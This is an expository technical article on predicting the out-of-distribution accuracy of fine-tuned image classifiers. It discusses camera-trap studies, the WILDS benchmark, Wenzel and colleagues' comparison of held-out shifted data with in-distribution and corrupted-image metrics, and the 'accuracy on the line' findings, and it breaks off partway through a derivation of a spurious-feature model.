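# Held-out shifted data as a predictor of out-of-distribution performance, and the risk of overfitting pretrained models to test sets

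## Distribution shift, pretrained models and three ways to overfit

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to a picture, such as a species name to a photograph of an animal. Developers fit it to labelled examples, the training data, and then measure its accuracy, which is how often it is right on a test set of other examples. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a low test error is evidence of good performance only on new samples from the distribution that supplied the training data. A distribution is the whole population of inputs and labels from which examples come, together with how often each kind occurs. When a model is used on data from a different distribution, researchers call the change a distribution shift.

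In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a model's accuracy on new examples from its training distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on examples from a different distribution. The target shift is the changed distribution that a developer cares about. Developers can seldom test on it in advance, so they look for another measurement that predicts how a model will perform on it. They might use ID accuracy, accuracy on images that an algorithm has blurred or otherwise corrupted, or accuracy on real shifted data from somewhere other than the target. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, compared these options across more than 31,000 classifiers and favoured real shifted data.

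### Animals at new camera sites

Ecologists need software to sort the pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used these pictures to isolate the effect of location. They chose 20 locations in the American Southwest, close enough together for the same animals to appear throughout, and trained a classifier on photographs from ten of them. They then tested it on photographs taken on other days at those ten locations and on photographs from nine new locations. It misidentified the animal in 19.06% of images from the familiar locations and 41.04% from the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups of locations, so Beery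 and colleagues doubted that it explained the higher error rate.

The scenery is a more likely cause. A fixed camera photographs the same trees and rocks for months, so if it sees mostly coyotes, a model can learn to predict coyotes from those trees. Models trained on a fixed set of stations learn to associate species with the background, vegetation and lighting of those stations, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026). Such a cue is a spurious feature, meaning that it helps prediction on the training distribution but misleads the model under some shift.

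Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with real shifts, give a compact way to write this down. Each camera is a domain $d$ with its own distribution $P_d$, and the training distribution is a weighted mixture of domains:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$$

A shift changes the weights $q_d$. The problem is called domain generalisation if the cameras in use had no weight in training, and subpopulation shift if the same domains return in different proportions. The measured drop in performance depends a good deal on the metric. On the benchmark's own camera-trap data, average accuracy fell from 75.7% at familiar cameras to 71.6% at new ones, while macro F1, which gives every species equal weight however rare it is, fell from 47.0 to 31.0.

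A model may score lower on shifted data because the new images are harder, not because of the shift. A cleaner comparison keeps the test images fixed and changes the training data. Koh and colleagues did this with tissue slides from several hospitals. They moved one of the ten slides from the test hospital into the training set, and accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. Evidently, at least some of the model's earlier errors came from unfamiliarity with that hospital's slides. Their argument for camera traps was weaker. They split the many cameras randomly between training and testing, so the two groups should be about equally difficult.

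### Pretraining, fine-tuning and choosing a version

Few developers now train a classifier from scratch. Most take a model that someone else has pretrained on a large general dataset, such as the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples for their task. Wenzel and colleagues did the same. For a fine-tuned model, "in-distribution" refers to the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data.

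For example, Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, adapted DeepFaune, an openly released classifier of European animals, to 28 British classes. Fergus replaced the model's last layer, which predicts the species, and at first trained only the new layer. Fergus then also trained the last four of the network's 24 blocks, at a much lower learning rate. The whole run took 48 minutes on one graphics processor.

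Such a run uses three sets of images. The training set is used to adjust the model's parameters. The validation set is used to choose between versions of the model, for instance versions trained for different lengths of time or at different learning rates. Fergus kept the version with the best validation score. The test set is used to estimate how well the chosen version works, and the estimate is unbiased only if the test set played no part in the choice.

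Pretraining has not solved the problem of new sites, but its severity now varies more from site to site. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model pretrained on biological images, at 546 camera traps without fine-tuning. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 of them and was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Fine-tuning on a site's own past photographs did not reliably help. In their results for 20 traps, plain fine-tuning on all the data gathered so far lowered average accuracy on the next period from 75.8% to 53.2%, while a more careful recipe raised it to 82.2%. Jeon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the scarcity of some species in the training data and to changes in animals and backgrounds between periods, which can shift the distribution even at a fixed camera.

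### What "held out" can mean

Researchers describe data as held out in at least three senses. They may mean unseen examples from a domain the model was trained on, such as new photographs from the same camera. They may mean a whole domain the model was not trained on, such as a new camera. Or they may mean data that nobody has used to make any choice about the model, such as its settings, its components or when to stop training. The camera-trap split in WILDS contains sets that are held out in some of these senses but not others.

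| Set | Images | Cameras | Unseen images | Unseen cameras | Kept out of model choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 | no | no | no |
| Validation (ID) | 7,314 | from the training cameras | yes | no | no |
| Test (ID) | 8,154 | from the training cameras | yes | no | yes |
| Validation (OOD) | 14,961 | 32 others | yes | yes | no |
| Test (OOD) | 42,791 | 48 others | yes | yes | yes |

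Koh and colleagues used the 32 validation cameras, which are new to the model, to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. The chosen model's score on those cameras is therefore likely to be a little too high. The ID test photographs were not used for any decision, but they all come from cameras whose backgrounds the model has already seen.

Even the weakest sense takes some care to satisfy. One passing badger can trigger a burst of nearly identical frames, and a random split will spread them across the training and test sets. Fergus linked images by capture records and visual similarity, then put each linked group entirely in one split. Between 16% and 18% of the validation and test images still shared a camera view with a training image, though with different content.

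The same project shows that a test set from a separate source may not be fully held out. For OOD testing, Fergus took 21,640 images from MammalWeb, a citizen-science archive that had developed separately from the training archive. These images influenced the choice of the component that finds animals in a picture. Fergus picked it partly because it found about 97% of the animals in this set, against 84% for the alternative. A check for exact copies then found that 1,039 of the images, or 4.8%, were already in the project's own archive, 954 of them in the training split. Some contributors' camera sites had evidently entered the training data as well. The set was therefore slightly compromised in all three senses of being held out.

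Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy and also reported results for the 1,850 images whose contributors had no overlap. The model scored 90.5% on these images and 88.8% on the larger cleaned set. This gives no sign that familiar sites had inflated the main result, although the subset is too small to reveal a difference of a point or two. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes a later project that kept training, model selection and testing separate from the start. Fergus split the training images by camera site, chose the released version using validation images from the same collection, and only then tested it on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, countries that had supplied no training data. The model named the species correctly in 90.1% of them.

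### Three problems under one name

A model overfits when it learns patterns in the data it has seen that do not hold elsewhere. "Overfitting to the test set" can refer to three faults, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the other two.

(a) *A model can specialise to the distribution of its fine-tuning data.* For example, a classifier might learn to rely on the backgrounds at ten camera sites. Its test score at those sites is an accurate estimate of its ID accuracy, and new photographs from the same cameras would give a similar score, so the fault shows up only on photographs from other sites.

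(b) *Adaptive overfitting to a finite sample.* A developer scores many versions of a model on the same test photographs and keeps the best, whose lead is partly luck. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 90% and make independent errors. On a test set of 500 photographs, the best will score about 93% on average, but it will average only 90% on new photographs from the same cameras. Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

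(c) *Contamination* occurs when the test photographs, or close copies, were already in the training data. It can inflate a model's score even if nobody ever compared that model with another. The 954 MammalWeb images in Fergus's training split are a small example, and a search for byte-identical files would have missed any that someone had resized. With pretrained models, the search may be impossible. Koh and colleagues left MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector, out of their benchmark's baselines partly because its makers had released the model but not its training images.

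Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, set out the arithmetic that separates a changed distribution from an overused test set. Let $L_S$ be a model's error on the original test set $S$, which came from distribution $D$, and $L_{S'}$ its error on a new test set $S'$ from distribution $D'$. Then

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

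where $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the errors one would find with unlimited data. The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, the amount by which tuning on $S$ has made the error on $S$ look too low. Adaptive overfitting belongs here, and so would contamination, since Recht and colleagues treat training directly on the test set as the extreme case. The second bracket is the distribution gap. Specialisation widens it, but so does a $D'$ that is harder for every model. The third is ordinary sampling error in the new test set. For one model nobody can tell the first two brackets apart from the scores alone, which is why Recht and colleagues compared many models.

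Wenzel and colleagues speculate that large pretrained models run a minimal risk of overfitting "to the downstream test set", which sounds like (b), but in their conclusions they write of "overfitting on the transfer distribution", which is (a). Their evidence, that models with better ID accuracy tended to have better OOD accuracy too, fits the second wording. It does make it unlikely that luck on the ID test sets produced most of the differences between their models, because luck would not carry over to other datasets. But the correlation could still be strong if repeated selection had moderately inflated the scores. It could also be strong despite contamination, particularly if contamination raised every model's score by a similar amount. Testing for (b) requires a fresh sample from the same distribution, and testing for (c) requires searching the training data or using test material newer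 than the model.

### Predicting a score nobody can measure yet

Developers need a predictor because they usually can't gather and label a good sample of the target shift. The new cameras may not be in the forest yet, or the relevant satellite images may not be taken until next year. Even when images exist, labeling them takes a lot of work; Fergus reviewed all 21,640 MammalWeb candidates by hand. Jeon and colleagues list predicting whether a pretrained model will succeed at a new site among the open problems of their field.

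In classical theory, as Miller and colleagues summarise it, the difference between a model's ID and OOD accuracy cannot exceed a suitable measure of distance between the two distributions. The bound is loose. At a distance of 0.3, a model with 85% ID accuracy could have any OOD accuracy from 55% to 100%. The bound also does not indicate which of two models will do better on OOD data.

Researchers therefore test a predictor empirically. They score a pool of models with the predictor and on shifted data that they do have, then measure how closely the two sets of scores move together. A correlation coefficient expresses this as a number from 1 (they rise together perfectly) through 0 (no consistent tendency) to −1 (one falls as the other rises). The ordinary version measures how close the points, one per model, lie to a straight line. Spearman's rank correlation, which Wenzel and colleagues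 use, first replaces each score with its rank. For example, if four models have ID accuracies of 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% and OOD accuracies of 50%, 52%, 53% and 70%, the points do not form a line, but the models rank in the same order on both measures, so the rank correlation is 1. If the middle two models swapped OOD accuracies, it would drop to 0.8.

Rank correlation is suited to picking one model from several, where only the order matters. But a few very poor models in the pool can raise it even when the predictor does not distinguish between the good ones. It also does not measure how much performance drops under the shift. In the example above, every model is at least 25 points worse on the shifted data, which an ecologist would need to know before deciding whether to rely on any of them.

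## How one test score predicts another: the study of 172 dataset pairs

Before 2022, research groups tended to favour different predictors of OOD accuracy and to test them on different models and data. Some relied on corrupted images, and others on how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues compared the main predictors in one experiment, using the same models and shifts.

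### Datasets, models and measurements

Wenzel and colleagues sorted 36 public image datasets into ten tasks. The datasets within a task share the same classes but differ in style or origin. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. When a model is fine-tuned on the photographs, its accuracy on unseen photographs is the ID accuracy, and its accuracy on each of the other three datasets is an OOD accuracy. Any of the four datasets can be used for fine-tuning, so PACS yields 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of a fine-tuning dataset and a target. The four tasks from the WILDS benchmark yield one pair each, because the researchers used the benchmark's ready-made ID and OOD test sets.

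| Task | Datasets | Pairs | Held-out datasets per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 12 | 2 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 12 | 2 |
| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product pictures, ordinary photographs | 12 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita | four camera-trap locations | 12 | 2 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 30 | 4 |
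| SVIRO | interiors of ten vehicles | 90 | 8 |
| Camelyon17 | tissue slides from different hospitals | 1 | none |
| FMoW | satellite images from different years and regions | 1 | none |
| iWildCam | photographs from different camera traps | 1 | none |
| RxRx1 | cell images from different laboratory batches | 1 | none |

More than half of the pairs come from SVIRO, a dataset of computer-generated images of vehicle rear seats. *SVIRO* (Dias Da Cruz, Wasenmüller and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to study how models generalise after training on a small range of variations. Wenzel and colleagues tag such simulated scenes as artificial, along with sketches and clip art. By their tags, only 30 of the 172 pairs go from one set of real images to another. They call all the shifts natural because nobody made the target images by running an algorithm over the ID images, but most of the shifts are very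 different from a move to a new camera site.

The nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, were widely used or recent designs: three convolutional networks (ResNet-50d, DenseNet and EfficientNetV2), three transformers (ViT, DeiT and Swin) and three simpler networks (MLP-Mixer, ResMLP and gMLP). Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each one on each of the 36 datasets, using either all the training images, 100 per class or ten per class. They also tried two learning rates, two training lengths and three ways of adding variety to the training images, and they fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer. That makes 72 runs per architecture and dataset, or 23,328 in all. A preliminary sweep over more learning rates and training lengths presumably accounts for most of the other runs in their total of over 31,000.

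The study recorded six metrics for each model. Classification error is 100% minus accuracy. Negative log-likelihood is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Expected calibration error measures the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Demographic disparity measures how much the model's predictions differ between two groups of images that an algorithm has separated. The last two metrics are adversarial errors at two strengths of attack, in which an algorithm alters each image very slightly to cause a mistake.

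Wenzel and colleagues measured all six metrics on the ID and OOD test sets. For the corruption test, they applied 17 types of corruption at five severities to the ID test images and measured every metric except adversarial error on the corrupted images.

### Scoring the held-out data

For a given target, the held-out data are all the other OOD datasets in the same task. If a task has $n$ datasets, and a model $m$ was fine-tuned on dataset $i$ with dataset $j$ as the target, its held-out accuracy is

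$$H_{ij}(m) = \frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{k \neq i,j} \text{acc}_k(m)$$

where $\text{acc}_k(m)$ is its accuracy on dataset $k$. For a PACS model fine-tuned on photographs, with sketches as the target, this is the mean of its accuracies on art paintings and cartoons. If cartoons become the target, sketches replace them in the average. In SVIRO, the prediction for one unfamiliar car draws on results from eight others, which is more shifted data than most developers will have.

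Wenzel and colleagues took only one OOD set each from Camelyon17, FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1, so these four tasks had no held-out data in this study. WILDS contains other sets that could have served as held-out data. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists a validation hospital for Camelyon17, four validation batches for RxRx1 and 32 validation cameras for iWildCam, all separate from the test domains. The evidence in favour of held-out data therefore comes from the other six tasks, where only 26 of the 168 pairs go from real images to real images.

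### Raw and adjusted predictiveness

To score a measurement $A$, Wenzel and colleagues take one dataset pair at a time. They compute Spearman's correlation $\rho$ between $A$ and accuracy on the target. They then average over the pairs in each task, and finally over the tasks:

$$\text{score}(A) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|T_t|}\sum_{i \in T_t}\rho(A_i, Y_i)$$

Here $K$ is the number of tasks, $T_t$ is the set of pairs in task $t$, and $A_i$ and $Y_i$ contain the models' values of $A$ and their target accuracies for pair $i$. The printed formula omits the factor $1/K$ needed for an average. Averaging in two steps gives every task the same weight. SVIRO therefore contributes a tenth of the ID score instead of more than half, but the single iWildCam pair also contributes a tenth.

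The study analyzes each pair separately because some datasets are harder than others. If every model had low ID and OOD accuracy on one pair and high accuracy on another, pooling the two would produce a rising trend even if ID accuracy didn't predict which models had higher OOD accuracy within either pair.

A high raw score does not show that a measurement is worth taking, since it may only repeat what ID accuracy has already revealed. The adjusted score is meant to test for this. For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts target accuracy $y$ from ID accuracy $x$, and they keep the residual, which is the part of each model's target accuracy that the line does not explain:

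$$r_m = y_m - (a + b\,x_m)$$

They then correlate the measurement with these residuals instead of the target accuracies, and average as before.

Five invented models show how the two scores can differ. All the figures are percentages, apart from the residuals, which are in percentage points.

| Model | ID | Corrupted | Held-out OOD | Target | Target predicted from ID | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
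| A | 90 | 70 | 65 | 60 | 62.2 | −2.2 |
| B | 88 | 69 | 70 | 63 | 59.6 | +3.4 |
| C | 86 | 66 | 60 | 55 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| D | 84 | 64 | 64 | 57 | 54.4 | +2.6 |
| E | 82 | 61 | 58 | 50 | 51.8 | −1.8 |

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation for $n$ models is $1 - 6\sum d^2 / (n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. ID accuracy ranks the models A, B, C, D, E, while the target order is B, A, D, C, E. Four models are off by one place, so $\sum d^2 = 4$ and the correlation is 0.8. Corrupted accuracy gives the same order as ID accuracy, so its correlation is also 0.8. Held-out accuracy gives the target order, so its correlation is 1.0.

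The fitted line is $y = 1.3x - 54.8$, and the residuals put the models in the order B, D, E, C, A. Against this order, $\sum d^2$ is 26 for corrupted accuracy and 14 for held-out accuracy, which gives adjusted correlations of −0.3 and 0.3. Held-out accuracy ranked the models perfectly before the adjustment, and its correlation drops from 1 to 0.3 because model A has the second-best held-out accuracy but falls furthest below the line. The adjusted correlation is high when a measurement picks out models that do better than their ID accuracy predicts, and these need not be the best models.

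The adjustment is also incomplete, because it removes the effect of ID accuracy from the target but not from the measurement. Fitting a second line to predict corrupted accuracy from ID accuracy, and using the residuals instead of corrupted accuracy itself, raises the correlation in this example from −0.3 to 0.9. Doing the same with held-out accuracy raises its correlation from 0.3 to 0.9. But the corrupted residuals are all smaller than one percentage point, so a modest test set could not measure them reliably, whereas the held-out residuals range from −3.4 to +4.6 points.

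### What the measurements added

ID error had an average rank correlation of about 0.49 with error on the target, the highest of any metric computed on the ID test set. Corrupted error had 0.44, but its score after adjustment was 0.01. Wenzel and colleagues conclude that corrupted error provides no information beyond ordinary ID error. The two errors had an average correlation of 0.68. With ordinary correlations, and a correlation of that size between the two errors, the missing second step of the adjustment would multiply the adjusted score by only about 1.4, so its absence probably does not affect the conclusion.

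An average of 0.01 could still result from useful correlations in some tasks and misleading ones in others. Wenzel and colleagues found signs of such variation when they grouped the pairs by type. Corruption metrics were more predictive when models moved from artificial images to real ones than the other way around. Better values for calibration error and demographic disparity were associated with higher OOD accuracy on Terra Incognita but lower OOD accuracy on FMoW.

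Held-out OOD error had a higher raw score than any ID metric, perhaps because other shifted datasets expose some of the same weaknesses as the target. The raw scores are not quite comparable, since the ID score covers all ten tasks and the held-out score can cover only six. Held-out error also remained informative after adjustment, which is better evidence because the adjusted score measures what held-out error adds to ID error on the same pairs. For every metric with a held-out version, not only accuracy, the value on held-out data was the best predictor of that metric on the target.

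Among the other measurements, ID calibration error did not predict OOD accuracy, and adversarial error added little once ID error was known. A model's accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test images, measured before any fine-tuning, was among the strongest predictors after adjustment, and its accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet added little further information. ImageNet accuracy is therefore an easily obtained extra clue for a developer choosing between pretrained models, but it can't help with choosing between two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

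The measurements ranked in the same order under ordinary correlations as under rank correlations. Wenzel and colleagues also graded the tasks by difficulty, measured as the fraction of ID accuracy that models lost under the shift. ID error was the best ID metric at most levels, and the strength of the correlations did not clearly depend on difficulty.

### A separate factor for shifted data

The study also approached the question by factor analysis, a method of describing many measured quantities in terms of a few hidden ones. Wenzel and colleagues made a table with one row for each model fine-tuned on a full dataset, up to 7,776 rows, and 16 columns for the metrics on ID, corrupted and OOD data. They approximated each column $c_i$ as

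$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1}f_1 + \lambda_{i2}f_2 + \lambda_{i3}f_3 + \lambda_{i4}f_4$$

where the $f$s are the hidden factors and each loading $\lambda$, between −1 and 1, measures how strongly a factor contributes to that column. They kept four factors because only these accounted for at least as much of the variation as a single average column.

One factor contributed heavily to classification error, log-likelihood and adversarial error on both clean and corrupted images. It also contributed to error on OOD data, which fits the finding that ID error predicts OOD error fairly well. A second factor appeared in almost every OOD metric and almost nowhere else. The metrics on corrupted images had almost none of this factor, so they resembled ID metrics much more than OOD metrics. The other two factors corresponded to calibration error and demographic disparity.

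This agrees with the adjusted scores, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the table pools models fine-tuned on all 36 datasets, which Wenzel and colleagues avoid doing when they compute correlations. Shifts reduce accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. DeiT, one of the better architectures, averaged more than 85% accuracy at familiar locations in Terra Incognita and about 34% at new ones. On iWildCam, its accuracy at new cameras was within two points of its ID accuracy, and on RxRx1 it was below 10% on both test sets. Such differences between tasks could produce an OOD factor even if every model responded to each shift the same way.

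### Four patterns in the scatter plots

For each of the 172 pairs, Wenzel and colleagues also plotted every model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues had reported that such points lie close to a rising line across a wide range of models and shifts. In Wenzel and colleagues' larger collection, a rising line was only one of four common patterns.

| Pattern | Example (fine-tuning data → target) | Where it was common |
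|---|---|---|
| Rising line | DomainNet: clip art → sketches | OfficeHome, DomainNet, FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1, part of PACS and VLCS |
| Vertical line | PACS: sketches → photographs | SVIRO, Camelyon17, part of PACS and VLCS |
| Horizontal line near zero | DomainNet: infographics → quick drawings | part of Terra Incognita |
| No clear trend | Terra Incognita: location 46 → location 38 | part of Terra Incognita |

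A vertical line means that models with nearly the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different OOD accuracies. Researchers call this underspecification because the training data allow several solutions that work equally well in distribution and don't determine which one a model will learn. Held-out data are most useful here, since ID accuracy can't distinguish the models. A horizontal line means that every model does badly on the target. With no good model to find, a better predictor would be of little use.

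The patterns depend mostly on the task. At most 69 of the 172 pairs show a rising line, even if every pair in PACS and VLCS is counted, while nearly all of SVIRO's 90 pairs show a vertical one. ID accuracy looks like a better predictor when tasks are weighted equally, since five of the ten generally showed a clear relationship. Few tasks may therefore have a correlation near the average of 0.49. For example, five tasks with a correlation of 0.90 and five with 0.08 would give the same average.

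The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Miller and colleagues found strong correlations on FMoW and iWildCam and a weaker one on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. Wenzel and colleagues also saw rising lines on the first two but a vertical line on Camelyon17, and they dispute only that the rising line is the general rule.

None of the 172 plots showed models with better ID accuracy doing systematically worse on the target. Wenzel and colleagues infer that raising ID accuracy is still a good strategy even where the relationship is loose, and this supports their speculation that overfitting is a small risk. But the strategy has little support where the plot is a vertical line or a shapeless cloud, and there a developer who picks the model with the best ID accuracy should not expect it to be the best on the target.

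### Random seeds and the choice of models

A less interesting possible explanation for vertical lines is that the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad. Wenzel and colleagues rejected this, arguing that the best pretrained architectures should then come out on top OOD on every dataset, whereas the ranking seemed largely random from one pair to the next. But the ranking would also look random if much of the OOD variation came from chance events in training, such as the initial values of the new last layer or the order of the training images. Repeating each run with a different random seed, the number that sets these choices, would show how much they matter, but Wenzel and colleagues ran each configuration only once because of the cost. Although their averages rest on many runs and should be fairly stable, they don't show how much of the spread in a single plot would remain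 if the runs were repeated.

On Camelyon17 at least, chance plays a large part. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) took ten copies of one DenseNet architecture that differed in their pretraining seed and retrained only the last layer. After ten passes through the training data, the copies had similar ID accuracies but different OOD accuracies, so plotting them together reproduced the vertical line. When Teney and colleagues plotted each copy separately and included shorter training runs, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose slightly for nearly every copy. They argue that studies which rely on a variety of architectures miss such trends because the differences between networks hide the trend within each one. The absence of falling lines among the 172 pairs therefore partly reflects which models Wenzel and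 colleagues plotted.

The choice of models may also have strengthened the positive correlations between ID and OOD accuracy. Some of the outlying points in each plot were models that had failed to train properly because of their settings, and such models tend to do poorly on every dataset. The architectures had also been pretrained with different procedures and, in ViT's case, on a larger version of ImageNet. Wenzel and colleagues warn that this confounds comparisons between architectures. It may also affect the correlations, since a better pretraining procedure can raise both ID and OOD accuracy. When a developer is choosing between fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model, pretraining doesn't vary, so ID accuracy might be a weaker guide than the study suggests.

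All the models in the study were image classifiers, and Wenzel and colleagues assumed that the target contains the same classes as the fine-tuning data. Koh and colleagues built the iWildCam test sets without images of species that were missing from the training set. A camera at a real site may well photograph such species, and none of the 172 pairs measures how a model performs on those images.

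## Ordinary test accuracy as a predictor

Using in-distribution (ID) accuracy as a predictor requires no extra measurement, because developers already record it. In Wenzel and colleagues' study, its rank correlation with target accuracy averaged about 0.49, but other groups have reported correlations ranging from nearly perfect to negative. Much of the difference comes from which models each group compared and which shifted examples it averaged over.

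### A straight line through thousands of models

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and transformers. For each shift, they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy after rescaling both with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The function converts an accuracy of 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, which stretches the scale near 100%, where a model has to remove most of its remaining errors to gain a point or two. For most of the shifts, the models fell close to a rising straight line on these axes, a pattern known as accuracy on the line.

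The table gives some of the results. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set made the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
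| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a new test set made the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new camera traps | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new camera traps | 63 | 0.536 |

The lines mostly ran below the diagonal, so models lost accuracy under the shift, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time moved it along the line, as did training on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues argue that where the pattern holds, one can find the best model for shifted data by finding the best one on the ID test set. For several shifts, they conjecture that the line predicts OOD accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the standard way on ID data alone.

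Like a rank correlation, $R^2$ can be high across models of widely varying accuracy even if the line orders the best few poorly. This matters little when $R^2$ is 0.997, but the camera-trap lines fit much less closely, and a developer choosing among good models for a new site would be comparing models near one end of a line.

Models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW fell on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, they formed a different line, and its position seemed to depend on weight decay, which penalises large parameters during fine-tuning. Two iWildCam models with the same ID accuracy can therefore have different expected OOD accuracies if only one was pretrained.

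Some shifts produced no clear line. On the tissue slides of Camelyon17, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Neither averaging each model over ten training runs nor ImageNet pretraining removed the spread. One possible cause is that patches from the same slide or hospital look alike, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than patches. Miller and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10 by filling a test set with altered copies of a few pictures, and OOD accuracy became more variable. The linear fit was also poor ($R^2 = 0.44$) on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel.

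### Why a line might appear

To explain the pattern, Miller and colleagues analysed a simple case. There are two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and inputs with $d$ dimensions. Within each class, inputs follow a normal distribution centred on $y\mu$ with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The shift replaces $\mu$ with $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies $\sigma$ by $\gamma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its accuracy before the shift is

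$$\text{acc}_D = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

Substituting the shifted mean and standard deviation, and then applying the probit function, gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{D'}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_D) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, the same for every classifier. The second depends on how closely the shift aligns with the classifier's weights. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so this term has a typical size of $\beta/(\gamma\sigma\sqrt{d})$ and vanishes as $d$ grows. Miller and colleagues' simulation used $\alpha = 0.7$, $\gamma = 1$ and 100,000 dimensions. At that slope of 0.7, classifiers with ID accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% should have OOD accuracies of about 81.5%,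 87.5% and 94.8%.

The derivation assumes that the shift direction is unrelated to what the models have learned. An adversary who knew the weights could choose $\Delta$ so that the models no longer fall on the line. Pretraining data could also contain information about $\Delta$, which would let pretrained models score above the line.

The derivation also requires the inputs' covariance to keep the same shape under the shift. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, and noise of equal size in all directions obscures the directions with little variation. Two models with the same ID accuracy can then lose different amounts of accuracy, depending on which directions they use. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The derivation assumes data far simpler than real images,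 but this experiment could have contradicted its prediction.

### Effective robustness

If better ID accuracy normally brings better OOD accuracy, then a high OOD score alone does not show that a training method handles shift well. Effective robustness is how far a model's OOD accuracy lies above what its ID accuracy would predict:

$$\text{ER}(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \Phi\!\left(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)) + b\right)$$

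Here $a$ and $b$ are the slope and offset of the line fitted to models trained in the standard way on ID data. Wenzel and colleagues' adjusted score uses a similar quantity, the residual from a straight line, without the probit rescaling.

Miller and colleagues obtained positive effective robustness by applying ImageNet models directly to CIFAR-10, whose classes ImageNet covers, without fine-tuning. These models lay above the usual line and nearer the diagonal, which suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the ID data. The models were still below the diagonal, so another part probably comes from harder test images.

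A change that makes a model worse can also raise its effective robustness. If coin flips replace half of the answers from the simulated classifier with 95% ID and 87.5% OOD accuracy, its accuracies fall to 72.5% and 68.8%. The line predicts only 66.2% OOD accuracy at that ID accuracy, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about 2.5 points. Miller and colleagues mention this kind of mixture as an exception to their conjecture and recommend reporting both accuracies alongside any claim of improved robustness.

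### When better ID accuracy means worse OOD accuracy

A spurious feature can make the line slope downward. Teney and colleagues show this with a linear model in which some features predict the answer equally well everywhere and others predict it well only on the ID data. In a simplified version with one feature of each kind, the quantity to predict is $y = x + \varepsilon$, where $x$ is the reliable feature and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. The second feature is $z = y + \alpha\eta$, where the noise $\eta$ also has variance 1 and its scale $\alpha$ differs between distributions.

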